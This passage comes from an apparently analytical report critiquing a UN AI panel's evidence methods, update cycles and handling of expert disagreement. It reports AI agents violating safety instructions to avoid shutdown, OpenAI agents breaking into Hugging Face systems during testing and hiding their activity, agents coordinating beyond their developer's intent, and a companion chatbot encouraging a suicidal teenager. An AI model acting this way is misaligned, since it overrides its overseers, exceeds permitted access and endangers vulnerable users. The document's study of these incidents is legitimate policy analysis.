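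Remote work, the explanation associated with the economists Lambert and Schindler, is harder to dismiss. Computer-based jobs suit both AI and working from home. A firm whose senior staff are rarely in the office may find beginners difficult to train and hire experienced people instead, which would produce much the same age pattern as AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap persists when they control for remote work by occupation, using Lambert and Schindler's data. This strengthens the case for AI, but a statistical control only accounts for what it measures, and the share of jobs done from home is a poor measure of how well firms train their juniors.

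Evidence on how people use AI is more useful here. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to assist their own work. Neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce that pattern.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic, although by November 2022 they had returned to roughly their earlier relative position. They also acknowledge that the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms and exposed jobs.

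The remaining weak point is that the gap shrinks after controlling for education. Graduates in general may have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may be best at the written, codified knowledge that universities teach, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect from the estimate. More payroll data of the same kind won't distinguish between these explanations.

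Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they are not estimating a causal effect. The case that AI is at least one cause looks stronger than it did a year ago, mainly because the gap outlasted the rise in interest rates. A minister could reasonably start watching graduate hiring on this evidence, but it would be a mistake to tell parliament that AI has destroyed 19% of entry-level jobs.

### Evidence that comes from AI developers

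Even this payroll study relies partly on AI companies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues take their main exposure ratings from work that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to judge tasks. To separate AI use that replaces workers from use that assists them, they rely on Anthropic's records of what people ask its model Claude to do. They check their results against other exposure measures, but only the companies have full records of how people use their systems.

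The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns about this kind of dependence in safety testing, where the companies under evaluation largely design the methods and government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. Tucker and colleagues reply that the Panel's own capability claims rest heavily on "developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence", and that the Panel doesn't say how it corrects for this.

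The Panel's reference list allows a check:

| Claim in the Preliminary Report | Source | Connection to developers |
|---|---|---|
| The top score on Humanity's Last Exam rose to 45% | Scale AI's leaderboard | Scale AI sells training data to developers |
| Scores on FrontierMath, a mathematics test, rose from 19% to 88% | Epoch AI | A research institute, but OpenAI funded the test's development |
| The length of task agents can complete doubles every four to seven months | METR | A non-profit that depends on developers for early access to some models |
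| AI generates 75% of developers' new code | A blog post by Google's chief executive | A developer |
| New models found flaws in major operating systems that were decades old | Anthropic | The developer of the main model |
| Firefox's monthly security fixes rose to 423 | Mozilla, which makes Firefox | A user of the model |
| Attackers hijacked coding agents in up to 84% of attempts | A preprint by academic researchers | None apparent |
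| ChatGPT has nearly a billion weekly users | OpenAI's statement on a funding round | A developer raising money |

Tucker and colleagues are largely right, but the 75% figure is a better example than the one they chose, the doubling time of agents' tasks. That doubling time is measured by METR, which doesn't sell AI models. The Panel attributes the 75% figure to "AI developers" in general, but its source is a single company describing itself.

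By a rough count, AI developers or their staff wrote 30 of the 386 references. Many of these only document that a model exists or what a company's safety policy is, and the company is the right source for that. Relying on developers is a problem mainly for claims about what the newest systems can do, which are also the claims governments find hardest to check.

A claim about health care is weaker than any in the table. The Panel reports that an AI assistant in a national health app reached 93% accuracy in sorting patients, against 85% for "a comparable foreign solution". It names neither product and doesn't say who ran the test. It cites a trade magazine article about a product of SberHealth, part of the Russian group Sber. One Panel member is a managing director at Sberbank. Nothing in the report suggests that he supplied the figure, but readers should be able to see in the text where a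 claim like this comes from.

Excluding developers' evidence would be a poor correction, because the Panel would then have very little on the newest models. For each headline claim about capability, the Panel could start by stating who designed, ran and paid for the test, and whether anyone independent has repeated the result. The Firefox figures are useful here because Mozilla counted fixes to its own software. Readers can also check the arithmetic. The Panel calls the change a 1,000% surge, but going from 20 or 30 fixes a month to 423 is an increase of at least 1,300%.

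The Panel would also have to consider what the company gains from each claim. A developer's claim that its agents save customers money needs more outside support than its admission that an agent ignored instructions. This rule has limits because a warning can also be an advertisement, as when a developer announces that its model is dangerously good at hacking.

Over a few years, the Panel could keep a list of developers' claims that outsiders later tested. If eight in ten claims about coding held up, but only four in ten about medical advice, the Panel would know how far to discount new claims in each area. This testing would need independent testers with deeper access to the models than companies now usually give them. Governments could require companies to provide that access.

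### From documented cases to prevalence

Much of the Panel's evidence on mental health consists of individual cases. The Panel describes a 14-year-old boy who told a companion chatbot about severe distress. According to his mother's testimony to Congress, the chatbot stayed in character, didn't suggest professional help and encouraged him shortly before he took his own life.

If the record is accurate, one well-documented case can show that a product on sale to the public failed in a specific way when a user was at risk of suicide. The company could fix that failure without knowing how common it is, and a regulator could demand that it do so. The case can't show how many users are at risk, or whether chatbots raise the number of suicides. The claims in a lawsuit are also only allegations until a court rules on them. The Panel is careful about this in its text, but its heading for the case,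 "Fatalities linked to sycophancy", sounds more settled.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also reports that at least 24% of US adults use chatbots for therapy and companionship, and that studies document harmful responses in 9% of interactions. Multiplying these percentages doesn't show how many people are harmed, because the first is a share of adults and the second is a share of interactions. It would be a mistake, for example, to take 24% of the about 267 million US adults, which is 64 million people, and conclude that 9% of them, or nearly 6 million, were harmed.

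That calculation would be wrong at every step. The 9% is a share of interactions, not people, and one person may have hundreds of conversations. A harmful response doesn't always lead to harm. The Panel cites nothing in the sentence with the 9%, so readers can't tell whether the figure comes from ordinary conversations or from prompts that researchers wrote to provoke bad answers. The 24% has two references, one on patterns of use in the US and one on a single mental-health companion. The second can provide little evidence about the whole adult population.

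Judging whether chatbots contribute to suicides requires comparing the number of deaths with the number expected without chatbots. At the average US rate of roughly 14 suicides per 100,000 people a year, about 9,000 people in a group of 64 million would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. Some of them would have talked to a chatbot beforehand. People who turn to chatbots in distress probably already have a higher risk, so comparing them with the general population would make chatbots look more harmful than they are. Chatbots could also prevent some deaths, and these would not appear in court cases.

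Researchers would need several further studies to learn how common such cases are. They could run the same set of conversations through the main chatbots to measure how often each responds dangerously. Companies could let outsiders count, under privacy rules, how often users in crisis receive such responses. Epidemiologists could then follow users and similar non-users over time. They could also run trials for milder outcomes such as loneliness, where the Panel reports short-term benefits comparable to those of human contact.

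The Panel has better evidence on sexualised deepfakes of children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated abuse images and videos in 2025. This count of cases depends partly on how hard analysts look. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, estimates that 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. That estimate is much closer to what a government needs to decide how many police officers and counsellors to pay for.

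### Evidence from rich, English-speaking places

The UNICEF estimate is unusual because those 11 countries are all in the Global South. The Panel acknowledges that most evidence on AI's impacts comes from high-income, English-language settings, and that policies based on that evidence may not work where two thirds of the world's workers live.

The employment case shows how serious the gap is. A payroll company has no record of someone who sells phone credit at a market or does unregistered translation work at home. If AI halved that translator's income, neither the American nor the Danish method would detect the loss. Work by the International Labour Organization and the World Bank in Latin America found that workers most exposed to generative AI are urban, educated and formally employed. That suggests smaller effects in poorer countries at first, but it could also mean that AI threatens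 the few secure office jobs that young graduates there compete for.

English-language safety tests leave a similar gap, because models are more likely to produce unsafe answers in languages with little training data. The Panel also observes that safeguards may not fit local patterns of misuse. For example, a tester in California is unlikely to try a scam that uses mobile money and a local language, as one in East Africa might.

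When the Panel does have evidence from poorer countries, its strength isn't always clear. Health workers in Rwanda "responded positively" to an AI tool that translated to and from Kinyarwanda, while studies of similar support in Kenya, in English, "demonstrated improved outcomes". Only the Kenyan finding is about what happened to care rather than what users thought, and its source is a preprint from May 2026 whose lead author, Bilal Mateen, sits on the Panel. The work may be excellent, but other scientists hadn't yet reviewed it for a journal.

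The Panel asks countries to update their statistical systems to measure AI's effects. Countries could begin cheaply by adding a few questions about AI to household labour surveys, which many already run and which include informal workers.

### Grading unlike evidence

Medicine has a widely used method for weighing evidence, called GRADE. Reviewers don't grade single studies. They take all the evidence on one outcome, such as deaths from heart attacks, and rate how certain they are about the effect as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five reasons:

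- flaws in how researchers ran the studies
- results that disagree without explanation
- patients, treatments or outcomes that differ from those in question
- too few people or events
- signs that unwelcome results went unpublished

They can raise it if the effect is very large, if higher doses have bigger effects, or if the likely biases would have made the effect look smaller than it is.

Parts of the Preliminary Report would benefit from this kind of grading. The claim that AI caused the fall in young Americans' employment would start at low confidence because the evidence doesn't come from a randomised experiment. Reviewers might raise the rating if the decline grew steadily with exposure to AI, and lower it again for the pre-pandemic divergence. They would lower it further when advising a minister in Kenya, where the labour market is very different. Most would probably finish at low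 or very low. The claim that the gap exists in ADP's payrolls deserves much more confidence. By grading the two claims separately, the Panel would stop readers from transferring their confidence in the numbers to the explanation.

GRADE is poorly suited to safety tests because testers are often looking for a single failure. If one tester gets a model to help with a cyberattack that its safeguards should have blocked, that proves the safeguards can fail, and no trial is needed. A thousand unsuccessful attempts prove much less, since the next tester may try something new. Under GRADE, a single case would rate very low and a large, consistent set of results much higher, which is almost the reverse of what a security team needs. The value of a safety test depends more on how hard the testers tried, how closely the test resembled real use, and whether the model could detect that it was being tested.

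The Panel cites a count by the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning group, of at least 14 known wrongful arrests in the US after police relied on facial recognition. In nearly all of them, the person arrested was Black. In rights analysis, each arrest matters as a possible violation of that person's rights, even if the system is accurate for millions of other people. Whether an arrest was unlawful depends on the facts, the law in that state and how courts have interpreted it. A high court ruling can settle that legal question, which more surveys can't do. But to show that the technology makes more mistakes with Black faces, lawyers need engineers to measure error rates, and someone has to find out how often police search for people in each group.

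Even medical researchers have found that a single hierarchy of evidence is not enough. They developed CERQual, a companion to GRADE, for interviews and other qualitative research. Reviewers use it to judge whether the studies were sound and whether the data support the finding, are sufficient, and come from a relevant setting.

An AI assessment body could therefore begin with the type of claim. A reproducible test or a well-documented incident is strong evidence that something can happen. To establish how many people it happens to, the body needs a representative survey or complete records. To establish that AI caused it, the body needs a trial or a very good comparison group. Showing that it is unlawful requires legal sources from the right jurisdiction. For each type of claim, assessors can still ask GRADE's questions about bias and relevance, and also ask who produced the evidence.

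The Panel's 40 unpaid members can't grade every sentence, but they could grade the 20 or so claims in the executive summary, which is the part most ministers will read. Tucker and colleagues have asked the Panel to publish how it assesses evidence, and a short table of graded claims would be a practical way to start.

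## Reviewing and updating findings that age at different speeds

Even carefully graded claims go out of date, and some claims about AI do so within months. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that the best score on CyberGym, a test in which agents reproduce known flaws in real software, rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. The panel also reports that around a third of teachers use AI, but that figure is from 2024, and teachers' habits have probably changed since then. Testers can run a new model on CyberGym within days of its release, whereas a new survey of teachers in many countries can take a year or more.

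### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers need evidence before they make important decisions about AI, but the evidence lags behind the technology and may arrive too late to be useful. This is the evidence dilemma. A government that acts early may restrict the wrong thing. For example, the Panel warns that banning minors from all generative AI would also keep them from useful educational and health applications. But a government that waits may face harm it can't undo.

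The dilemma is worse for a joint report because its two halves rely on research that takes different amounts of time. Testers often need only days or weeks to measure what a model can do. Studies of people take longer, partly because researchers have to wait for effects to appear, and more funding cannot shorten that wait. A study of whether pupils who start using a chatbot in February still remember their algebra in June cannot have an answer before June. Researchers also have to recruit participants, analyse the results and get them through a journal's review. Effects on institutions take even longer to study, since a new law may take years to reach the courts.

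A joint report tends to describe the newest systems in one chapter and the social effects of much older ones in another. Readers can easily combine the two and conclude that today's agents have had little effect on schools or jobs, when the studies examined chatbots from two years earlier.

The Panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It suggests harder tests, better methods for looking inside models, and continued monitoring after release. The first two would improve only the technical evidence. Monitoring could also speed up some research on people, because records of how they use AI are available much sooner than survey results. But the Panel notes that developers have no common standard for analysing those records without invading users' privacy.

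### A trial that aged before publication

One of the best studies of a dangerous capability shows how quickly findings age. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to do biology tasks relevant to making a virus, either with AI models or with only the internet. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many people completed the whole set of tasks. The trial ran from June to August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026.

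The study took eight months from its first participant to publication. That is fast for a laboratory study of people, but developers had already replaced the models it used by then.

A null result like this one ages quickly. The trial found no clear benefit from mid-2025 models, but a better model could provide one. If the trial had found a large benefit, assessors could reasonably assume that later models would help at least as much, unless developers had added better safeguards.

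Other findings from the study will stay valid for longer. In 2027, novices will still need manual skill to handle cells and liquids, whatever a chatbot can explain to them. An assessor could keep using the trial to learn where beginners get stuck, while treating the comparison between groups as out of date.

The Preliminary Report doesn't make this distinction. In its list of evidence gaps, the Panel writes that "studies show" AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy bioengineered agents, but cites no study there. It adds that the extent of the risk is poorly understood. A minister would learn more if the Panel named the trial, gave the date of the models and cautioned against assuming that the result holds for newer ones.

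### How long other assessments take

Oweke reports that an assessment cycle takes six to seven years at the IPCC and three at IPBES, which gives both bodies time to review their drafts extensively. At the IPCC, outside experts comment on a first draft, then experts and governments comment on a second. Governments comment once more on the summary before they approve it. Authors have to respond to every review comment, and the 2021 report on physical science received more than 78,000. Its authors stopped considering new papers about six months before it came out.

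This works in climate science, where a paper from six months ago is still new, but it wouldn't work for assessing AI. If the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every seven months, the slower of the two rates in the Preliminary Report, it will grow more than a thousandfold in six years.

The *International AI Safety Report* has a yearly cycle. The first edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A year was too long to wait for some findings, so in October 2025 the report published a short "Key Update" on new capabilities and their implications, followed in November by a second on safeguards. A Key Update covers only what has changed, so its writers don't have to revise every chapter.

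The UN Panel also reports yearly and can publish thematic briefs in between. Its next report is due about ten months after the first. At the Panel's own growth rates, the length of task that agents can complete would increase by a factor of 2.7 to 5.7 in that time. Yearly reports are therefore frequent enough for most research on society, but not for statements about what the best agents can do.

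### How the Panel made the Preliminary Report

When the members first met in March 2026, they had no working methods. Guterres told them they had a few months to set some, choose priorities, form working groups and deliver an assessment (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). They did the work in three months, almost entirely online, with more than four meetings a week.

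In its account of this process, the Panel credits drafting staff and rapporteurs from UN bodies, but it doesn't credit any reviewers or mention any outside review. The rapporteurs may have corrected some mistakes, but they work for the UN and helped produce the report.

Governments didn't review the text either, as far as the public record shows. A UN transcript (2026) records an informal briefing for the General Assembly on 19 June, twelve days before publication, but a briefing is very different from written comments on a draft. The United Nations says the Panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval.

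The lack of outside scientific review matters more than the lack of government approval. A labour economist could have caught the mislabelled Danish result in an afternoon, and anyone who compared the executive summary with the chapters would have noticed the wrong baseline year for new jobs.

The deadline left little room for one, though. The United Nations had planned to present the Panel's "inaugural annual report" in July. The Panel instead called its report preliminary, and CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, says the first full annual report is still to come. Calling the report preliminary was honest, but it also means the Panel will have fewer excuses in 2027.

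### What had changed by October 2026

Three months is long enough to see which statements in the Preliminary Report are ageing. The table compares four of them with the situation in early October.

| Statement in July 2026 | Position in early October 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI systems have violated safety instructions "in laboratory settings" to avoid being shut down | Agents had also violated safety instructions in a developer's own operations, for other reasons |
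| New risks "may arise" from interactions between agents | Agents had coordinated in ways that their developer didn't intend |
| Employment of young Americans in AI-exposed jobs has fallen by roughly 15% relative to other jobs | The gap had reached 19% by June 2026 |
| AI eye screening in India prevented blindness where patients also received follow-up care | Still a sound reading of the evidence |

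The first two changed because of the same event. In July 2026, days after the report came out, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during cybersecurity testing. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* dates the agents' wider activity to between May and July, so some of the evidence already existed inside a company while the Panel was writing that such behaviour had appeared in laboratories. The Panel would have needed the company to detect the activity sooner and disclose it, which more frequent reports would not have achieved.

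The employment gap widened much more slowly, even allowing for a change in how Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure it, and the general finding stayed the same. The Indian finding has hardly aged, because it describes what a screening programme needs to help patients. Even with a better image model, the programme would still need a clinic to refer them to.

An update schedule has to follow individual claims rather than disciplines, because technical findings can stay useful for years and social ones can date quickly. The Panel's explanation of why language models produce fluent text more easily than factual text is technical, but it will probably still be useful in several years. On the social side, ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and a single court ruling can overturn a legal analysis in a day.

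### The first thematic brief

In the Preliminary Report, the Panel planned briefs on the environment, child safety and governance instruments, and mentioned others on areas such as courts and financial markets. Its first brief, published on 21 September 2026, instead examines the Hugging Face incident, using disclosures by both companies, an independent investigation by METR and wider research.

The Panel can evidently respond to a major event within about two months, which is an achievement for unpaid members. The brief separates what happened from what might happen with more capable agents, and it gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. Both choices should help it stay accurate for longer.

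It is less clear how much review the brief had. Oweke expected briefs to get less scrutiny than annual reports, but the difference may have been small, because the Panel describes no outside review of its first report either. It released the brief as an "advance unedited version". The accompanying press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), mentions no outside reviewers and repeats one long sentence. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reported that Guterres then encouraged experts from frontier AI labs and safety institutes to engage further. By then, news organisations around the world had covered the findings.

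An earlier check would have improved some of the wording. In the press release, Bengio says that the conditions for losing control came together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The agents did compromise real systems, but they did so during OpenAI's training and evaluations. A government deciding how to regulate tests needs to know both facts.

The brief's framing has drawn heavier criticism. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the Panel treats a failure of security and corporate oversight mainly as a problem with the model. They ask why the Panel chose this case first, and object to language that attributes motives to agents, such as a passage in which agents "willingly" give up a reward for the group's benefit. In their view, corporate liability law already gives governments enough reason to act, without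 a contested argument about catastrophic risk.

The critics have a point about the language. The Panel explains in the brief that words like "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand and don't imply humanlike minds, but "willingly" is hard to read as shorthand. Their criticism about responsibility goes too far. The Panel says in its press release that the immediate lesson is the failure to follow basic cybersecurity practices, and it discusses civil liability and insurance in the brief. Poor security can explain how the agents got out, but not why they tried to hide what they were doing. Still, a lawyer and a security engineer would probably have raised these objections if they had seen a draft, and the Panel could have answered them in the text.

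### Updating fast and slow findings separately

The most obvious remedy is to stop revising everything at once. If the evidence for a chapter of its yearly report hasn't changed, the Panel could leave that chapter mostly as it is and tell readers so. Members would then have more time for agents, cybersecurity and other subjects that had changed. They could also publish short revisions of the capability findings in time for the co-chairs' updates to the General Assembly.

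Each fast update would require checking the slow chapters. Suppose the Panel finds in November that agents have become reliable enough to work without constant supervision. Its education chapter may still hold, but any passage on jobs that assumes close supervision would be wrong. Whoever writes the update should have to list the findings elsewhere that the new finding affects.

Fast-moving subjects may also crowd out slower ones. If the Panel publishes on agents every few months and on discrimination every two years, governments will hear far more about agents. The first brief already replaced those the Panel had planned on child safety and the environment. Reserving a fixed share of briefs for slower subjects, perhaps one in every two, would limit this.

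For a few questions, the Panel could borrow the living systematic review from medicine. Reviewers search for new studies on a fixed question at regular intervals, often monthly, add those that meet their criteria, and revise the conclusion when the new evidence is strong enough to change it. This would suit the question of whether AI reduces hiring of young workers, because new payroll data arrive every month. It would be a poor way to cover a whole field, because someone would have to read all the new papers. The Panel reports that AI can cut the work of screening literature by roughly 60% in some settings, so it could try AI screening itself, with people checking a sample of the rejected studies.

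Frequent updates can also mislead. If reviewers rerun an analysis every month, chance alone will eventually produce an apparent effect, so they should decide in advance how much evidence would change their conclusion. Officials who quote a living document also need to know which version they read. The Panel already has a good rule for this. It will post new versions of its brief at the same address and list the earlier ones below.

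### Dates and conditions

Dating claims properly would take less work than any of this. The Panel describes the mathematics trial in Türkiye as a 2025 experiment, but the pupils used GPT-4 in autumn 2023. The journal article appeared in 2025, and the Panel's reference list contains a 2024 version of the paper. A reader who sees "2025" will assume that the chatbot was much newer than it was. For each important finding, the Panel could state when researchers collected the data, which system they studied and when a Panel member last looked for newer evidence.

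Readers can't tell from a finding's date whether it still holds, so the Panel could also state the condition on which the finding depends. For example, as long as people have to review agents' code, faster coding will increase the amount of code much more than the number of finished products. This could remain true through several generations of models. Once agents do most of the review, readers will know, without waiting for the next report, that the finding no longer holds.

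The Panel already attaches conditions to some of its forecasts. It says that agents will soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks "if this rate of improvement continues". The condition is useful, but "soon" has no date, so nobody could say in 2028 whether the forecast had failed.

Conditions also make the evidence dilemma less severe, because a government can prepare before the evidence arrives. For the novice trial, the Panel could say that a clear benefit in a repeat with newer models would overturn the earlier result. Ministers could then decide in advance how they would respond, and pay for the repeat. The Panel wouldn't have to recommend a response. Setting such conditions works only when researchers understand why a finding holds, and they often don't for newer topics such as companion chatbots.

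### Fitting in outside review

None of these remedies replaces review by people outside the Panel. Oweke explains that the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to set the Panel's rules of procedure, so they could introduce outside review without another General Assembly vote.

For the report due in May 2027, the slower chapters could go to outside reviewers in January and the chapters on capabilities and security in late March, with two weeks for comments. Each chapter would show the date its authors stopped adding evidence. This schedule leaves no time for several rounds of review like the IPCC's, but one round would have been enough to catch most of the slips in the first report.

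Before publishing a brief, the Panel could give five outsiders two weeks to review it, including at least two from a different discipline than its main authors. That would have delayed the first brief until early October, after the world leaders it was timed for had left New York. When the Panel thinks that is too long to wait, it could publish first and add the reviewers' comments to the next version. It should then say on the first page that nobody outside the Panel has checked the science, because most readers will take "unedited" to mean only that the brief may contain spelling mistakes.

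## Recording disagreement and confidence across disciplines

Outside reviewers can catch a wrong date or a mislabelled result, but they will also raise disagreements that checking cannot settle. An assessment body can keep its experts talking until they agree, or it can record what they disagree about and how sure they are. Forecasting researchers have tried the first approach on AI, and most of the experts kept their original views.

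### Whether experts converge when they deliberate

In 2022, the US-based Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to human survival. The 169 participants were 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. Over four months, they made forecasts alone, then in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, then in mixed teams. They could revise their forecasts at each stage.

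After months of discussion, the median expert saw a 20% chance that a catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median superforecaster saw a 9% chance. They were proportionally further apart on AI, with the experts giving human extinction caused by AI a 3% chance, about eight times the superforecasters' figure. The discussion had done little to narrow the gap between the two groups.

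Neither the experts nor the superforecasters were good at predicting AI progress. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad much earlier than many experts had predicted. In the tournament, experts had given this about a 9% chance, and superforecasters about 2%. The experts were closer, but one mathematics contest doesn't show which group has the better estimate of extinction risk.

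The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI. Eleven were worried, all of them experts in the field, and eleven were sceptical, most of them superforecasters. They read and debated each other's arguments and looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

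One of the best cruxes the participants found was whether independent testers would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Their forecasts implied that the answer would close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

Both groups spent weeks studying the other side's case, so ignorance of it can't explain much of their disagreement. They also expected fairly similar things in the next few years. They mainly differed in how they reasoned about events without a precedent. The sceptics assumed that large changes come slowly and wanted strong evidence before they gave up that assumption. The worried group thought they could learn little from past rates of change about machines more capable than people. The two groups nearly agreed about the next thousand years, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe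 harm and the worried group giving 40%.

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025) treats the project as a study of the limits of such collaborations. The project was a hard case because the organisers chose people for their disagreement, and its sample of 22 was small. The UN Panel's members may be easier to persuade, but they had little time. Co-chair Maria Ressa told reporters that they wrote the Preliminary Report in about a month and a half, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. If 40 people who had never worked together agreed on contested questions that quickly, they probably did so by finding wording that everyone could accept.

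### The same questions for economists and AI experts

On economic questions, the largest disagreements are within professions. The Forecasting Research Institute's standing survey, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), puts the same questions to leading AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy experts. One question in 2025 was whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a few famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter at 30%. These estimates are dated because AI has improved quickly at mathematics since then, but the experts gave them at the same time and about the same technology.

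A newer survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to what a joint assessment needs. It covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts and 38 superforecasters. The AI experts were split about evenly between company staff and policy researchers. Everyone forecast US growth and employment, first without conditions and then under three scenarios of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

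| Median forecast | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Yearly GDP growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Adults in the labour force in 2050, if AI progress is rapid | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% |

The largest gap between the economists' and AI experts' forecasts is 1.8 percentage points, for growth in the 2040s after rapid progress. Their forecasts for the size of the labour force differ by one point. The economists differ far more among themselves. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts for 2050 under rapid progress, the range was from about 45% to about 65% of adults in the labour force.

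The sample has weaknesses. The team contacted 4,866 experts to get these 121, and the economists who answered were younger and more often European than those invited. The team reweighted the economists' answers to allow for this but did not reweight the AI experts' answers.

Karger and colleagues also found in their survey that most of the disagreement remained when forecasters assumed the same AI progress. The Panel reports this result in a footnote to its economic chapter. The finding contradicts an explanation that Yoshua Bengio, the other co-chair, gave reporters when he presented the Preliminary Report. He said that economists typically reach different conclusions because they have different expectations of where AI is heading.

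Bengio could still be partly right. The scenarios fix what AI can do in 2030, but the long-run forecasts are for 2050. Two economists who both accept the rapid scenario may expect very different AI capabilities by 2050, and their disagreement would then count as economic even though some of it is technical. A survey that also fixed capabilities in 2040 could separate the technical disagreement from the economic.

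The paper also clarifies the Panel's 1.2% productivity figure. It is a forecast of total productivity growth, as the Panel's footnote states, although the main text describes it as AI's contribution. Productivity grew by 0.97% a year in the five years to 2025, so the economists expect annual growth to rise by about 0.2 percentage points from all causes. That increase is roughly three times the yearly effect that Acemoglu estimated for AI.

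### Technical disputes and disputes about institutions

When Karger and colleagues asked why rapid AI progress might add so little to growth, economists most often answered that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly. The best-known public argument about AI's future is also about how new technologies spread. In April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. The same month, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people within a few years.

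Later that year, the two groups wrote a joint article for the magazine *Asterisk* on what they agreed about. They accepted that AI which could do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology, and that until such systems exist, AI will be one. They also agreed that nobody has solved the problem of making AI reliably follow human intentions, and that governments need to be able to track what the companies are doing. The main disputes that remain are of different kinds:

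| Dispute | *AI 2027* | *AI as Normal Technology* | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI greatly speed up AI research? | Yes, once agents do most of the work | Experiments and real-world data will limit it | Technical |
| Can people control very capable systems? | Possibly not, and developers may not notice | Yes, with monitoring, limited permissions and other ordinary safeguards | Mostly technical |
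| How fast will firms and public services change? | Very fast, once AI is superhuman | Over decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous | Institutional |
| Will competition make people hand decisions to AI? | Yes, particularly between the US and China | Regulators and markets will often punish unsafe use | Institutional |

Sorting the disputes like this shows which evidence could settle them. A study of how slowly hospitals adopt software is strong evidence on the third row but almost none on the first, because the early part of *AI 2027* takes place inside one company and slow hospitals wouldn't delay it. To test the first row, researchers would need to know whether companies that write most of their code with AI are making discoveries any faster. Similarly, a new record on a coding test gives a minister no evidence about whether hospitals will change within five years.

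The rows aren't fully independent. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI needs experience from real use to keep improving, so slow adoption would also slow the technology's progress. An assessor would have to record that link, or readers will combine the rows as if they were independent.

### The IPCC's words for confidence and likelihood

The IPCC has for decades recorded disagreement and doubt in calibrated language, using fixed terms for confidence or probability, each with a stated meaning. Under its 2010 guidance, authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate agreement as low, medium or high. They use both ratings to judge their confidence on a five-step scale from very low to very high.

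If the finding concerns a well-defined outcome, and the authors have a model, a statistical analysis or a formal survey of experts behind it, they can also state how likely it is:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

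The confidence and likelihood scales measure different things. For example, a person can have very high confidence that a fair coin is about as likely as not to land heads.

The IPCC's working groups have never used its uncertainty scales in the same way. In the 2007 assessment, the physical scientists mostly gave likelihoods, the impact researchers mostly gave levels of confidence, and the group on cutting emissions described evidence and agreement in words. The InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC in 2010 and criticised the impacts group for attaching high confidence to vague statements with little evidence. The guidance issued later that year was supposed to make the groups more consistent. Scott Janzwood, who studied three IPCC special reports written under it, found in 2020 that authors relied more and more on confidence terms, and that those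 he interviewed were still unsure how the scales differed.

Social scientists have good reasons to avoid the likelihood scale. A climate modeller can run a model hundreds of times and count how often an outcome occurs, but nobody can rerun a country's labour market with and without AI. The probability that AI raises unemployment by 2030 also depends on taxes, training and employment law, which the governments reading the report decide. If the Panel put the probability at 40% and governments responded well, AI might not raise unemployment, and nobody could say whether the figure had been wrong.

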